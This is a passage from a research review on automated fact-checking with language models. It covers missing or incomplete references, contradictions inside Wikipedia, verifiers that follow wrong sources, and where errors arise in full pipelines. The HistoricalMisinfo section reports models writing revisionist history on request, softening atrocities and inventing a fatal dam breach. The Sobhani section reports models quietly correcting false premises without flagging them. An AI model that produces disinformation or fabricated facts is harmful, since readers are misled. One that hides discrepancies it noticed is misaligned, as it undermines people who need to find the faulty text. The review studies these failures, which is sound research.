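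Some of the labels are debatable. A master index may well be complete, but saying that it "lists these paper titles" doesn't quite establish that all of its titles are shown. The program that generated the examples also assigned the labels, people checked only a sample, and there is no human score for comparison. This objection does little to justify the models' answers, though, because a careful reader who doubted that the list was complete would answer "unknown" more often, and the models answered "no".

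### What the prompts changed

Min, Edemacu and colleagues tried seven prompts. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of cases where the correct answer was "unknown" but the model answered "no". The second is the share of cases where "no" was justified but the model answered "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
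| With the rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule and "if uncertain, answer unknown" | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule and a second look at the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Describe both scopes, then judge | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| Describe both scopes with reasoning, then judge | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

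Stating the rule helped every model, and adding reasoning helped further. Most of the other changes reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when uncertain halved its unjustified "no" answers but more than doubled the justified ones it missed. A second look made Qwen far more cautious and Gemma less cautious.

The last two prompts ask the model to write down what the question covers and what the reference covers before it decides, which helps to locate the errors. Without the reasoning step, the first mistake was in describing the reference's coverage in 45% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and in describing the question's scope in roughly a quarter.

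The second part of the benchmark uses real conference proceedings and American drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The full section justifies answering "no" because the phrase doesn't appear in it. A single subsection isn't enough to justify that answer, and neither is the summary at the top of the label, which is marked as incomplete.

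The effect of a prompt was even less predictable here. On the proceedings, giving Qwen the rule made it answer "unknown" every time, so it missed every justified "no". The same prompt made Gemma answer "no" almost every time, including for every partial list. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen gave 89% of the justified "no" answers, but Gemma still answered "no" for 97% of the partial lists. A prompt tuned on one model could therefore make another model perform worse.

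### Models told that the list is complete

The models in CROWN-QA often had to infer whether a reference was complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) removed that step by stating in the prompt whether the reference was complete. One example gives a single fact, that a piece of software called Service F passed its unit tests, and a rule that a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The model has to judge whether Service F may go live, with no information about whether it has approval.

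Each of the 320 scenarios appears under three instructions, which differ in how to classify a claim that isn't stated and doesn't follow from the rules. Such a claim is unknown under the first instruction and false under the second. Under the third, it is false if it concerns a kind of fact that the prompt lists as complete, and unknown otherwise. The third is closest to the situation with real references, which may list every president of a society but not every fellow.

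With this instruction, most models made the opposite of the main error in CROWN-QA. The table shows how often they were right when the fact was missing.

| Model | Listed as complete (correct answer "false") | Not listed as complete (correct answer "unknown") |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 5% | 52% |
| Mistral Small | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57% | 100% |
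| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek's two models and Mistral Medium never treated an incomplete list as complete, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had told them that absence meant "false". When the task was to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, every model except Maverick asked for more information in at least 21% of the cases where it should have denied the request. Some models also abandoned a correct answer partway through a conversation. Belardinelli and colleagues first declared every kind of fact complete, then declared only some kinds complete, including the kind needed to answer the question. Mistral Medium went back to "unknown" in a third of these cases and Llama 4 Scout in 97%.

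Llama 4 Maverick's nearly perfect score suggests that the instructions were clear enough to follow. Maverick came out in 2025, a year before the DeepSeek and Mistral models it beat, so general ability doesn't explain the ranking. The scenarios come from templates in stiff, formal language, so models may do better or worse with ordinary prose.

The two benchmarks tested different models with different wording, so their results don't show why the errors run in opposite directions. They do rule out a single correction, because an instruction to be more cautious would reduce the unjustified "no" answers in CROWN-QA but add to the needless "unknown" answers in *ClosureBench*.

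A program doesn't have this difficulty once a list's coverage is specified. *ClosureBench* generates its answer key with a few lines of logic that check whether a fact is stated or follows from the rules, and then whether facts of that kind are listed as complete. A fact-checking system could do the same with a complete list of office-holders, leaving the language model only to decide whether the claim matches an entry. That wouldn't help with Curie's invented lecture in Prague, since hardly any biography lists every lecture its subject gave.

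## References that are wrong or contradict each other

A complete list, like any other reference, settles a claim only if it is accurate. Many of the experiments described so far judged claims against Wikipedia. But different people write its articles, and two articles about the same event sometimes disagree. A verifier can then return "supported" or "refuted" for the same claim, depending on which article it reads.

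### Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system called CLAIRE to find such cases, which they describe in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. An ordinary verifier can stop once it finds a passage that settles the claim. CLAIRE keeps looking after it finds support, because another article may contradict it. Given a fact from one article, it works as follows:

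1. It searches the rest of Wikipedia, retrieving 15 passages per search.
2. When several people or things share a name, it looks them up and writes a note on how they differ. It also writes short explanations of technical terms.
3. It uses what it has found to choose the next search, for up to ten steps.
4. A language model compares the fact with the passages and gives a score from 0 (consistent) to 1 (contradicted).
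5. A person reads the evidence and decides.

The last step is necessary because the model raises many false alarms. In a random sample of 700 facts, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed only 23 as contradictions. Hired annotators spent an average of 6.5 minutes per fact on WikiCollide, a dataset that the same researchers built with CLAIRE's help. At that rate, reviewing the 44 flags would take almost five hours.

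Eight experienced Wikipedia editors still found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they liked. However, Semnani and colleagues chose articles they already knew contained several contradictions, so false alarms would be a bigger burden on a typical article. One editor reported being annoyed every time the tool was wrong.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

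The 23 confirmed cases are 3.3% of the 700 facts, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99% confidence. Semnani and colleagues call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions, but the true rate could be as low as 1.6% because of sampling error. Across English Wikipedia, a rate of 1.6% to 5.0% would be 38 million to 122 million facts.

A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is wrong, but not which one. The method also can't find an error that no other article contradicts, so this figure isn't Wikipedia's error rate.

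Even so, the figure is large enough to matter for audits such as *LLMpedia*, in which Wikipedia refuted only 1.2% of GPT-5-mini's claims. If even one Wikipedia fact in a hundred is wrong, some of those refutations may come from errors in Wikipedia. A model could also learn an error from Wikipedia in training, repeat it, and have the claim marked as supported.

Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect benchmarks built from it. In FEVEROUS, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with information elsewhere in Wikipedia, so an annotator who started from a different article could have labelled them "refuted". One possible reason this rate is higher than 3.3% is that many FEVEROUS claims combine several facts. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unambiguous answers, 4.0% of the answers conflict with another article. A verifier that finds the better source for one of these claims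 may be marked wrong.

In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared tables in Wikipedia with Wikidata, its sister database of structured facts, and found that mismatches were common. Some were real conflicts, while others came from missing data, facts that had changed over time or errors in the researchers' automated queries.

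### An architect with two ages

One contradiction in WikiCollide concerns the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. Wikipedia's article on another architect, Oscar Niemeyer, gave Costa's age as 29 in 1936, when a minister chose him to design a government building. Costa's own article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, so he turned 34 in 1936. The table shows how the verdicts on two claims depend on which passage the verifier receives.

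| Passage retrieved | "Costa was 29 in 1936" | "Costa turned 34 in 1936" |
|---|---|---|
| Niemeyer's article, with Costa's age in 1936 | Supported | Refuted |
| Costa's article, with his date of birth | Refuted | Supported |
| Costa's article, with a list of his buildings | Not enough information | Not enough information |

Each verdict is correct given its passage. A search may well favour the wrong passage, because a sentence with both an age and the year 1936 resembles the claims more than a date of birth does. The mistake probably came from confusing the two men, since Niemeyer was born in December 1907 and turned 29 in 1936.

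FEVEROUS contains a similar case. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

WikiCollide contains 955 facts from some of Wikipedia's most important articles, and 331 of them (34.7%) contradict another passage. The share is high because Semnani and colleagues first used a language model to discard facts for which it found no sign of a contradiction. Numbers account for 54.7% of the contradictions. In 42% of those, the two values differ by one unit, and many of these are dates.

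Small differences between references are hard to judge. For example, one article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. A second article identifies the object bearing the sentence, and a third dates that object to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century BC. WikiCollide counts this as a contradiction, but the object's date is approximate and only ten years from the boundary between the two centuries, so a cautious checker could reasonably abstain.

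### Passages that only seem to disagree

Jonathan Browning, a gunsmith born in 1805, had a son of the same name who was born in 1859. If a statement gave the son's year of birth, a verifier that matches names would compare it with Wikipedia's article on the father and return "refuted", because a person has only one year of birth. Every system that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things with the same name. One of them, CLAIRE, also raised false alarms about rounded numbers and facts from different periods.

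On WikiCollide's test set, CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1%, where 50% is chance. A simpler system that searched once and judged once reached 73.0%, so the extra searching helped only a little. These systems ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. CLAIRE's score may also be too high, because annotators relied on the evidence it had gathered and could have labelled a contradiction it missed as "consistent".

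Two official documents can give different values and both be right. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Bangladesh's customs rules, where a new order replaces an old one from a stated date. The duty-free baggage allowance for airline crew was 100 US dollars in 2012, 300 in 2016 and 150 from June 2025. An order from 2016 therefore supports the claim that the allowance was 300 dollars in 2020, but it would mislead a verifier checking a claim about late 2025. To tell whether two different values conflict, a verifier needs the period each document covers.

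### Whether to follow a wrong reference

A verifier that follows a wrong reference endorses a falsehood, while one that overrides the reference from memory may reach the right answer but is no longer checking the claim against the reference. Suppose a verifier has only the Niemeyer article and must check the true claim that Costa turned 34 in 1936. Its designer could choose any of four policies.

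| Policy | Result for Costa | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reference | Refuted | The verifier rejects a true claim because of someone else's mistake. |
| Override it from memory | Supported, if the model remembers his date of birth | The reader wrongly assumes that the reference supports the claim. |
| Flag the conflict | A note that the reference and the model's memory differ | A person has to settle it, and many flags are false alarms. |
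| Consult another source | Supported, if the search finds Costa's own article | Each check takes longer, and the second source may have copied the first. |

When a verifier follows the reference, anyone can trace its verdict back to a sentence and correct that sentence. This is a reasonable default when people maintain the reference and want to find its mistakes. A verifier can flag an error only if it can compare the reference with a second passage or a memory of the fact. When the only passage is wrong and its subject is an obscure person, the verifier has neither and can't flag the error.

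Of these policies, only consulting another source brings in new evidence, but the sources have to be independent. A website that copies Wikipedia would repeat its errors and appear to confirm them.

Models don't consistently follow any one of these policies unless instructed to, and sometimes not even then. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed Egypt's population in a table to 12. A Claude Sonnet model looked up both countries, received 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, and still answered that Egypt had more people. It did so in all three runs, even when the question began with "According to the table below". Egypt does have more people in reality, but the answer contradicts the table. Many people would want a model to disregard such an obvious error, but also to mention that it had done so.

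A model's memory works best against obvious errors. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o wrong reference answers to questions about recent facts, its accuracy at following them fell by 33 points if the wrong answer was a random one of the same type, but by only 8 if it was plausible. Abbas and colleagues found that a model was more likely to reject a false date if it was a century off than if it was a few years off. Many of Wikipedia's contradictions are between numbers that differ by a single unit, so a model relying on memory would probably miss them.

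Earlier studies seem to disagree about how often models stick to memory when a text contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept 47% of their remembered answers, with a 2024 experiment, in which they followed the text 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. The 2021 researchers only swapped one name for another, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

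### Asking a model to check the passage

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured the drawbacks of different instructions. They had a language model write three passages for each of 3,629 questions about dated news events: one supporting the correct answer, one supporting a plausible false answer, and one containing no answer.

The baseline prompt told models to use the passage and their own knowledge and, when the two conflicted, to give the answer they believed. The Verify prompt told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. The table shows results for events that happened before the models' training ended.

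| Model | Gave the false answer after a false passage, baseline → Verify | Answered correctly after a true passage, baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% |

Verify made every model worse on both measures. One question asked which caucus two members of the US Congress, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar, had tried to form in April 2021. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether it received the true passage or the false one. With Verify, it abstained after reading the true passage and answered "Freedom First Caucus" after reading the false one.

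The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority rather than from the check itself. On 902 questions about recent events, Lai and Huang also told models to prefer the passage without checking it. That increased the number of false answers, and adding the check reduced it. But a check can't do much when the model has only the passage to go on, because a false passage can still be relevant, complete and coherent.

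A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had lost on the older events. This works only where the model already knows the answer. On events from after their training, models with the baseline prompt gave the false answer 72% to 94% of the time. A fact-checker is therefore least able to notice a wrong reference when the fact is new or obscure, which is also when it most needs the reference.

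### When a false passage and the correct document appear together

Sobhani and colleagues asked nine models 116 questions, each of which followed a false statement about the customs rules and depended on it. For example, one statement attributed a change in a customs code to an order from 2015, when an order of 1 July 2016 had made the change. The models answered the questions with no other document, with clauses retrieved by a search, and with the correct source documents. In the last two cases, the researchers told the models in the prompt that the official documents were authoritative.

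| | No document | Retrieved clauses | Correct documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the false value | 65% | 15% | 16% |
| Gave the correct value | 14% | 50% | 66% |
| Strict accuracy of the best model | 7.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

In the logs from Sobhani and colleagues (first two rows), models given the correct documents adopted the false value in about one answer in six and gave the correct value in about two in three. Strict accuracy is much lower because it requires every date in the reference answer as well as the right meaning, so an answer that rejects the false statement but leaves out the date of one order fails. Sobhani and colleagues conclude from the low strict accuracy that models trust a confident false premise over an authoritative text, but their logs support a milder conclusion.

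In the logs, models also rarely flagged a conflict, noting a discrepancy in 7% of answers without a document and about 26% with one. So they usually corrected the false statement without mentioning it, which is enough for someone who only wants the answer but doesn't help someone who needs to find and fix the faulty text.

A correct document can also lead to a wrong answer if the model misreads it. Across all the benchmark's tasks, adding the correct document turned a right answer into a wrong one for 5.5% of questions. Without the document, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered that a set of rules came into force on 5 June 2016. Given the document, which has dates in both the Bangla and Gregorian calendars, it answered 2 June.

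### Contested history

Another source can settle which passage about Costa's age is wrong. Governments and political movements also promote accounts of the past that contradict the work of most historians. A verifier will mark such an account as supported if the account appears in its reference.

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has a factual account, based on mainstream scholarship, and a revisionist account that a government or movement has promoted. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, the factual account describes an explosion in a Soviet nuclear waste tank that contaminated villages in the Urals. In the revisionist account, it was a small industrial accident and reports of radiation were rumours.

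A language model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post, a debate and a fact-check. A second set of requests pushed for the revisionist account, for example by asking for a post to defend a country against "false accusations". Three models, including the one that wrote the first set of requests, then judged whether each response was closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. The table shows the share of responses that most judges did not place closer to the factual account.

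| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

After neutral requests, the models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often, they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid. A claim-by-claim checker can easily miss an omission, because every remaining sentence may be true. Some responses also contained inventions. One model, asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, invented a dam breach on 24 August that killed hundreds of people.

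The right-hand column shows that the models write what a user asks for, which differs from how they would judge a claim. Their responses were among the most factual when users asked for fact-checking, and among the least factual when users asked for museum labels or social media posts.

### Who decides which account is the reference

Ortu and colleagues chose the events and wrote both accounts without professional historians. They relied mostly on English-language or Western sources, and seven countries make up 84% of the entries. They acknowledge these limitations and write that they don't treat the accounts as definitive. But their instructions to the judges label one account "ground truth" and the other "disinformation".

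Under the instructions, the judge must also fail a response that understates the scale of an atrocity, but must not fail one for giving a higher death toll than the reference. This makes sense in a test for denial and whitewashing, but it means a response can pass with a wrong number that an ordinary fact-checker would refute.

At least one entry, titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", contradicts itself, because its factual account dates the launch to 1968. A verifier using this entry as its reference could accept either year. Guinea also had a high rate of non-factual responses, 38% across 50 events, which might reflect the models' ignorance, poor documentation or mistakes in the references.

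References that people write carefully can still contain errors. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked 386 human solutions to logic problems, and only 52% passed every test. Most failures were incomplete citations, but 21 steps contained errors in reasoning.

Ortu and colleagues had five people rate 30 responses to see whether people agreed with the judges. The judges matched the majority of the raters 86% of the time, but the raters agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This check tests only how well the judges compared responses with the two accounts. Checking whether the accounts are right would take historians who know the sources in each country's language.

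Splitting a contested account into atomic claims can narrow the dispute. Both accounts of the war between China and Vietnam place it in 1979, so a list of dated events can settle the year, but not their disagreement over whether China's attack was a "self-defensive counterattack". A verifier can still use official statements to check that the Chinese government described the attack that way, even if they don't show whether the description was fair.

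## Where a complete fact-checking system makes its errors

Most of the experiments so far gave the verifier its reference text. A complete fact-checking system starts with a claim and a large collection of documents, so it can fail to find the evidence or misjudge the evidence it finds. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors, but they need different fixes, since improving the search won't correct a misjudgment of the right passage.

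Two November 2026 studies by the same five Czech researchers separate these errors. One traces the evidence through the system, and the other gives every system the same evidence and varies how the systems reach a verdict.

### Tracing the evidence from the store to the verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* uses 293 claims, with 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. The writers of the FEVER 2.0 claims tried to make them hard for verifiers. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. It gives the evidence as questions and answers, and adds "conflicting evidence" to the usual three verdicts.

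The system has five components:

1. Retrieval searches a store of documents and returns up to 40 candidate passages.
2. A search controller decides whether to search again and what to search for.
3. Selection picks at most eight passages for the judge.
4. The judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, returns a verdict and says which way each passage points.
5. A validation program changes the verdict to "not enough information" if the judge's own answers don't back it up.

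The datasets' annotators had marked the evidence for each claim, so the researchers could check whether it was in the store, among the candidates and in the final selection. They assigned each error to the first of these stages where any of it was missing. If all the evidence had reached the judge, the error arose after the final selection.

They repeated the test with two sets of stores. The small stores held only annotated evidence, which came to 46 passages for all the FEVER claims. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. The table covers the 228 claims that have annotated evidence, with one search per claim.

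| Where the error arose | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved but not selected | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to return a valid answer | 4 | 2 |
| All the evidence reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
| **Total errors** | **62** | **90** |

The small stores were made small so that evidence would be easy to find, and one search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims. Their results therefore show how many errors remain when finding the evidence is easy. In the full stores, evidence was missing or not retrieved in 65 of the 90 errors.

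The two columns measure slightly different things for AVeriTeC. In the small stores, the evidence is the annotators' written answers. In the full stores, it is the web pages the annotators cited, and a page counts as delivered if any passage from it reaches the judge, even an irrelevant one. All 37 cases of missing evidence are AVeriTeC claims with at least one cited page absent from the archive. The system still judged 23 other claims correctly despite a missing page.

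The system made 27 errors on Wikipedia claims with evidence in each setting. Accuracy fell because of the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", which the table leaves out. The system judged 49 of them correctly with the small stores but only 14 with the full ones. For 39 of these claims, the small stores had nothing on the subject. The full store had related pages, and with those the judge usually returned "supported" or "refuted". This resembles the trouble that Qiu and colleagues' classifiers had with near misses, although nobody checked whether some of the new verdicts were justified.

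More searching didn't solve the problem. With the full stores, an agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single-search system. The agent did slightly better on two datasets, slightly worse on the third, and 1.5 points worse on 714 further Wikipedia claims, all within the margin of error. Differences of a few points mean little because a second run of the single-search system changed 32 of its 293 verdicts, even though the judge received identical input for 292 of the claims.

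### Correct verdicts that a safeguard removed

When the judge had all the evidence, its most common error was to abstain. In the small stores, the system returned "not enough information" for 33 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted and for which all the evidence was present. The judge abstained on 15 of them. On the other 18, it reached a verdict, but the validation program overruled it.

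One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge received a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. It reasoned that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage was marked as supporting, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". The same contradiction occurred in four other cases. Taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer in all five.

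Another, more harmful rule required an extra check on claims about what someone had said. It identified these claims by matching a list of reporting verbs, so it also matched the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states". The extra check withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Overall, validation reduced accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a system would get by always answering "refuted". Validation made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims.

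Some of the judge's own abstentions are defensible. The annotators marked the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film as refuted because the evidence described it as science fiction, but a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators marked these claims as refuted, while the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages didn't address the event itself. The judge would be right under *LLMpedia*'s rule, which requires a statement that contradicts the claim.

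### Larger models and multiple roles

In the companion study, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the search. They gave every system the same passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixing the annotated evidence with items written for other claims on similar topics. The annotators had labelled 105 claims supported, 105 refuted, 45 not enough information and 45 conflicting.

The Tribunal is a multi-role procedure that was compared with single judges. Two roles, the Advocate and the Challenger, quote passages as evidence for or against the claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An Auditor then reads each quotation without being told which side it is meant to help. The program accepts a quotation only if the Auditor reads it the same way as the role that proposed it. It then works out the verdict from the accepted quotations. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

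In the table, a "decision" is any verdict other than "not enough information". The last column comes from a test in which the systems received only the passages written for other claims.

| System | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Decisions | Share of decisions correct | Decisions with the evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 43 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 21 |
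| Majority vote of five 9B verdicts | 196 | 212 | 77% | Not tested |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 38 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B Auditor | 153 | 149 | 79% | 25 |

The 27B judge was more accurate than the 9B judge on the claims it decided, but it abstained far more often. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming the men. The 9B judge treated the missing names as a minor gap and returned "supported", which matched the annotators' label. The 27B judge abstained because nothing in the evidence linked those names to the event.

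The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger judge arguably followed it more closely. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the prompt with the 9B model and turned off the models' extended reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models are worse at fact-checking. It does show that someone who swaps in a larger model without testing it may get fewer correct verdicts.

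Across six combinations of models, the Tribunal got between 153 and 164 claims right. It abstained on almost half the claims and never labelled a conflicting claim correctly, because the program returns "conflicting" only after accepting quotations on both sides. The Tribunal worked better combined with a single judge. Using the all-9B Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the 9B judge's verdict otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts, one fewer than the vote of five, with similar compute.

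The choice of Auditor affected the outcome most. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. The procedure therefore acts much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time. Unlike a vote, it records the quotations behind each verdict, which may be useful even if it is no more accurate.

### Decisions with the evidence withheld

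Withholding the annotated evidence is similar to the round-by-round deletion test, except that it removes what the annotators marked instead of what the verifier cited. Without that evidence, a system should usually abstain, but all four systems in this test still gave verdicts on some claims.

Between 63% and 81% of these decisions matched the annotators' labels, possibly because the models had memorized the answers or because a passage written for another claim happened to be relevant. Neither possibility explains the Tribunal's verdict on the claim that "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". One of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles quoted this mention as evidence against the claim, and the 9B Auditor accepted that the claim came from a prank site. The quotation was genuine, so the program returned "refuted". The 27B Auditor rejected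 the same quotation.

Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models differed in how readily they decided, not in how well they recognised missing evidence. This explains why the larger models did better here but worse when the evidence was present.

### Judges that pick a side

The 9B judge got 33 of the 45 "not enough information" claims right but only 7 of the 45 "conflicting" ones. The 27B judge got 38 of the first group right and 1 of the second. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studies why judges so rarely return "conflicting" when the evidence points both ways. The title is Xu's term for returning "supported" or "refuted" on a claim labelled "conflicting".

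The evidence on the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" generally refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. AVeriTeC labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu gave four newer judges the annotated evidence for 285 AVeriTeC claims, so search could not have caused their errors. The sample included 150 conflicting claims and 35 labelled "not enough information". The main prompt strongly encouraged "conflicting". It contained a list of four situations that call for that verdict, an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". A neutral prompt only named the four verdicts and briefly explained each. The table shows how often each judge wrongly returned "supported" or "refuted".

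| Judge | Conflicting claims, main prompt | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt | "Not enough information" claims, main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 20% |

The last column covers only 35 claims, so it is imprecise. But on a second dataset, which Xu built by joining supporting and refuting passages, three of the four judges wrongly took a side more often when evidence was lacking than when it conflicted.

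The judges often detected the conflict. In a separate conversation, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged the claim correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges did too poorly on this test for their results to be informative. The direct question may have drawn attention to conflicts that the judges missed when choosing their verdicts.

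Xu then had the judges list the evidence on each side before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, but its false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence rose from 9% to 20%. Much of the improvement came from answering "conflicting" more often overall. In 18 of the 27 cases where it still took a side, its list contained evidence against its verdict.

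One possible cause, which Xu mentions but doesn't test, is that ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing because they give no partial credit for admitting doubt. The incentive is stronger when few claims are labelled as conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report that these labels applied to 1.7% and 4.2% of the 1,000 test claims, respectively, so a system that never returned either verdict would lose at most 5.9 points of accuracy.

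This may help explain why no system in that competition scored above 0.1 on these two verdicts. The winner scored 33.17% overall. A correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also found adequate evidence. The seven teams had to use open models on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim, so the scores don't show what the strongest systems could do. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports scores close to zero on the same two verdicts for claims that combine images and text.

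Some of the supposed errors may come from doubtful labels. Xu had two people review 20 claims and mark those whose evidence should still count as conflicting. One marked three and the other marked two, with none in common. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people also disagree about when a qualification is serious enough to make the evidence conflicting. Xu therefore describes the rates as disagreement with the dataset, not as confirmed mistakes.

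### Evidence buried in a long prompt

A judge can also miss evidence because of where it appears in the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the annotated evidence at eleven positions, from the start of a prompt to the end, and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The same five open models then judged the claims in prompts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

Accuracy was usually highest with the evidence at the start or end of the prompt, and it tended to fall as the prompt grew. On FEVEROUS, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83% to 84% at every length when the evidence came first. When the evidence was 70% of the way through, the model scored 83% with the shortest prompt but 64% with 8,192 tokens, barely above its 62% with no evidence.

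Models sometimes judged claims less accurately with the long prompt than with no evidence. Qwen2.5-7B judged 75% of the climate claims correctly from the claim alone, but only 33% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through a 16,384-token prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied much less, so the effect depends on the model. The llama text was unrelated to the claims, whereas a real search returns passages on the same subject, which may be harder to ignore.

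The order of passages can matter in short prompts too. Pavlíček and colleagues put each claim to a vote of five verdicts, each based on the same passages in a different order, and all five agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims. Putting the most relevant passages first is an easy precaution, but it depends on the search ranking them correctly.

### True details that the source doesn't contain

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what judges miss. Its benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 summaries paired with source texts, and 1,121 of the summaries contain at least one statement that the source doesn't support. A model has to describe each error in its own words, and GPT-4o compares the descriptions with a list the researchers wrote.

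Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of four large models from 2024, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may do better. Results were worse on average when a model first decided whether each summary contained any errors and then listed errors only for the summaries it had flagged, because the first step wrongly cleared too many summaries.

The researchers read 150 missed errors from each model and sorted them into four types. In their example, the source describes a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid in a groundbreaking mission and later returned samples to Earth.

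| Type of missed error | Example in the summary |
|---|---|
| True detail that isn't in the source | The asteroid was Ryugu. |
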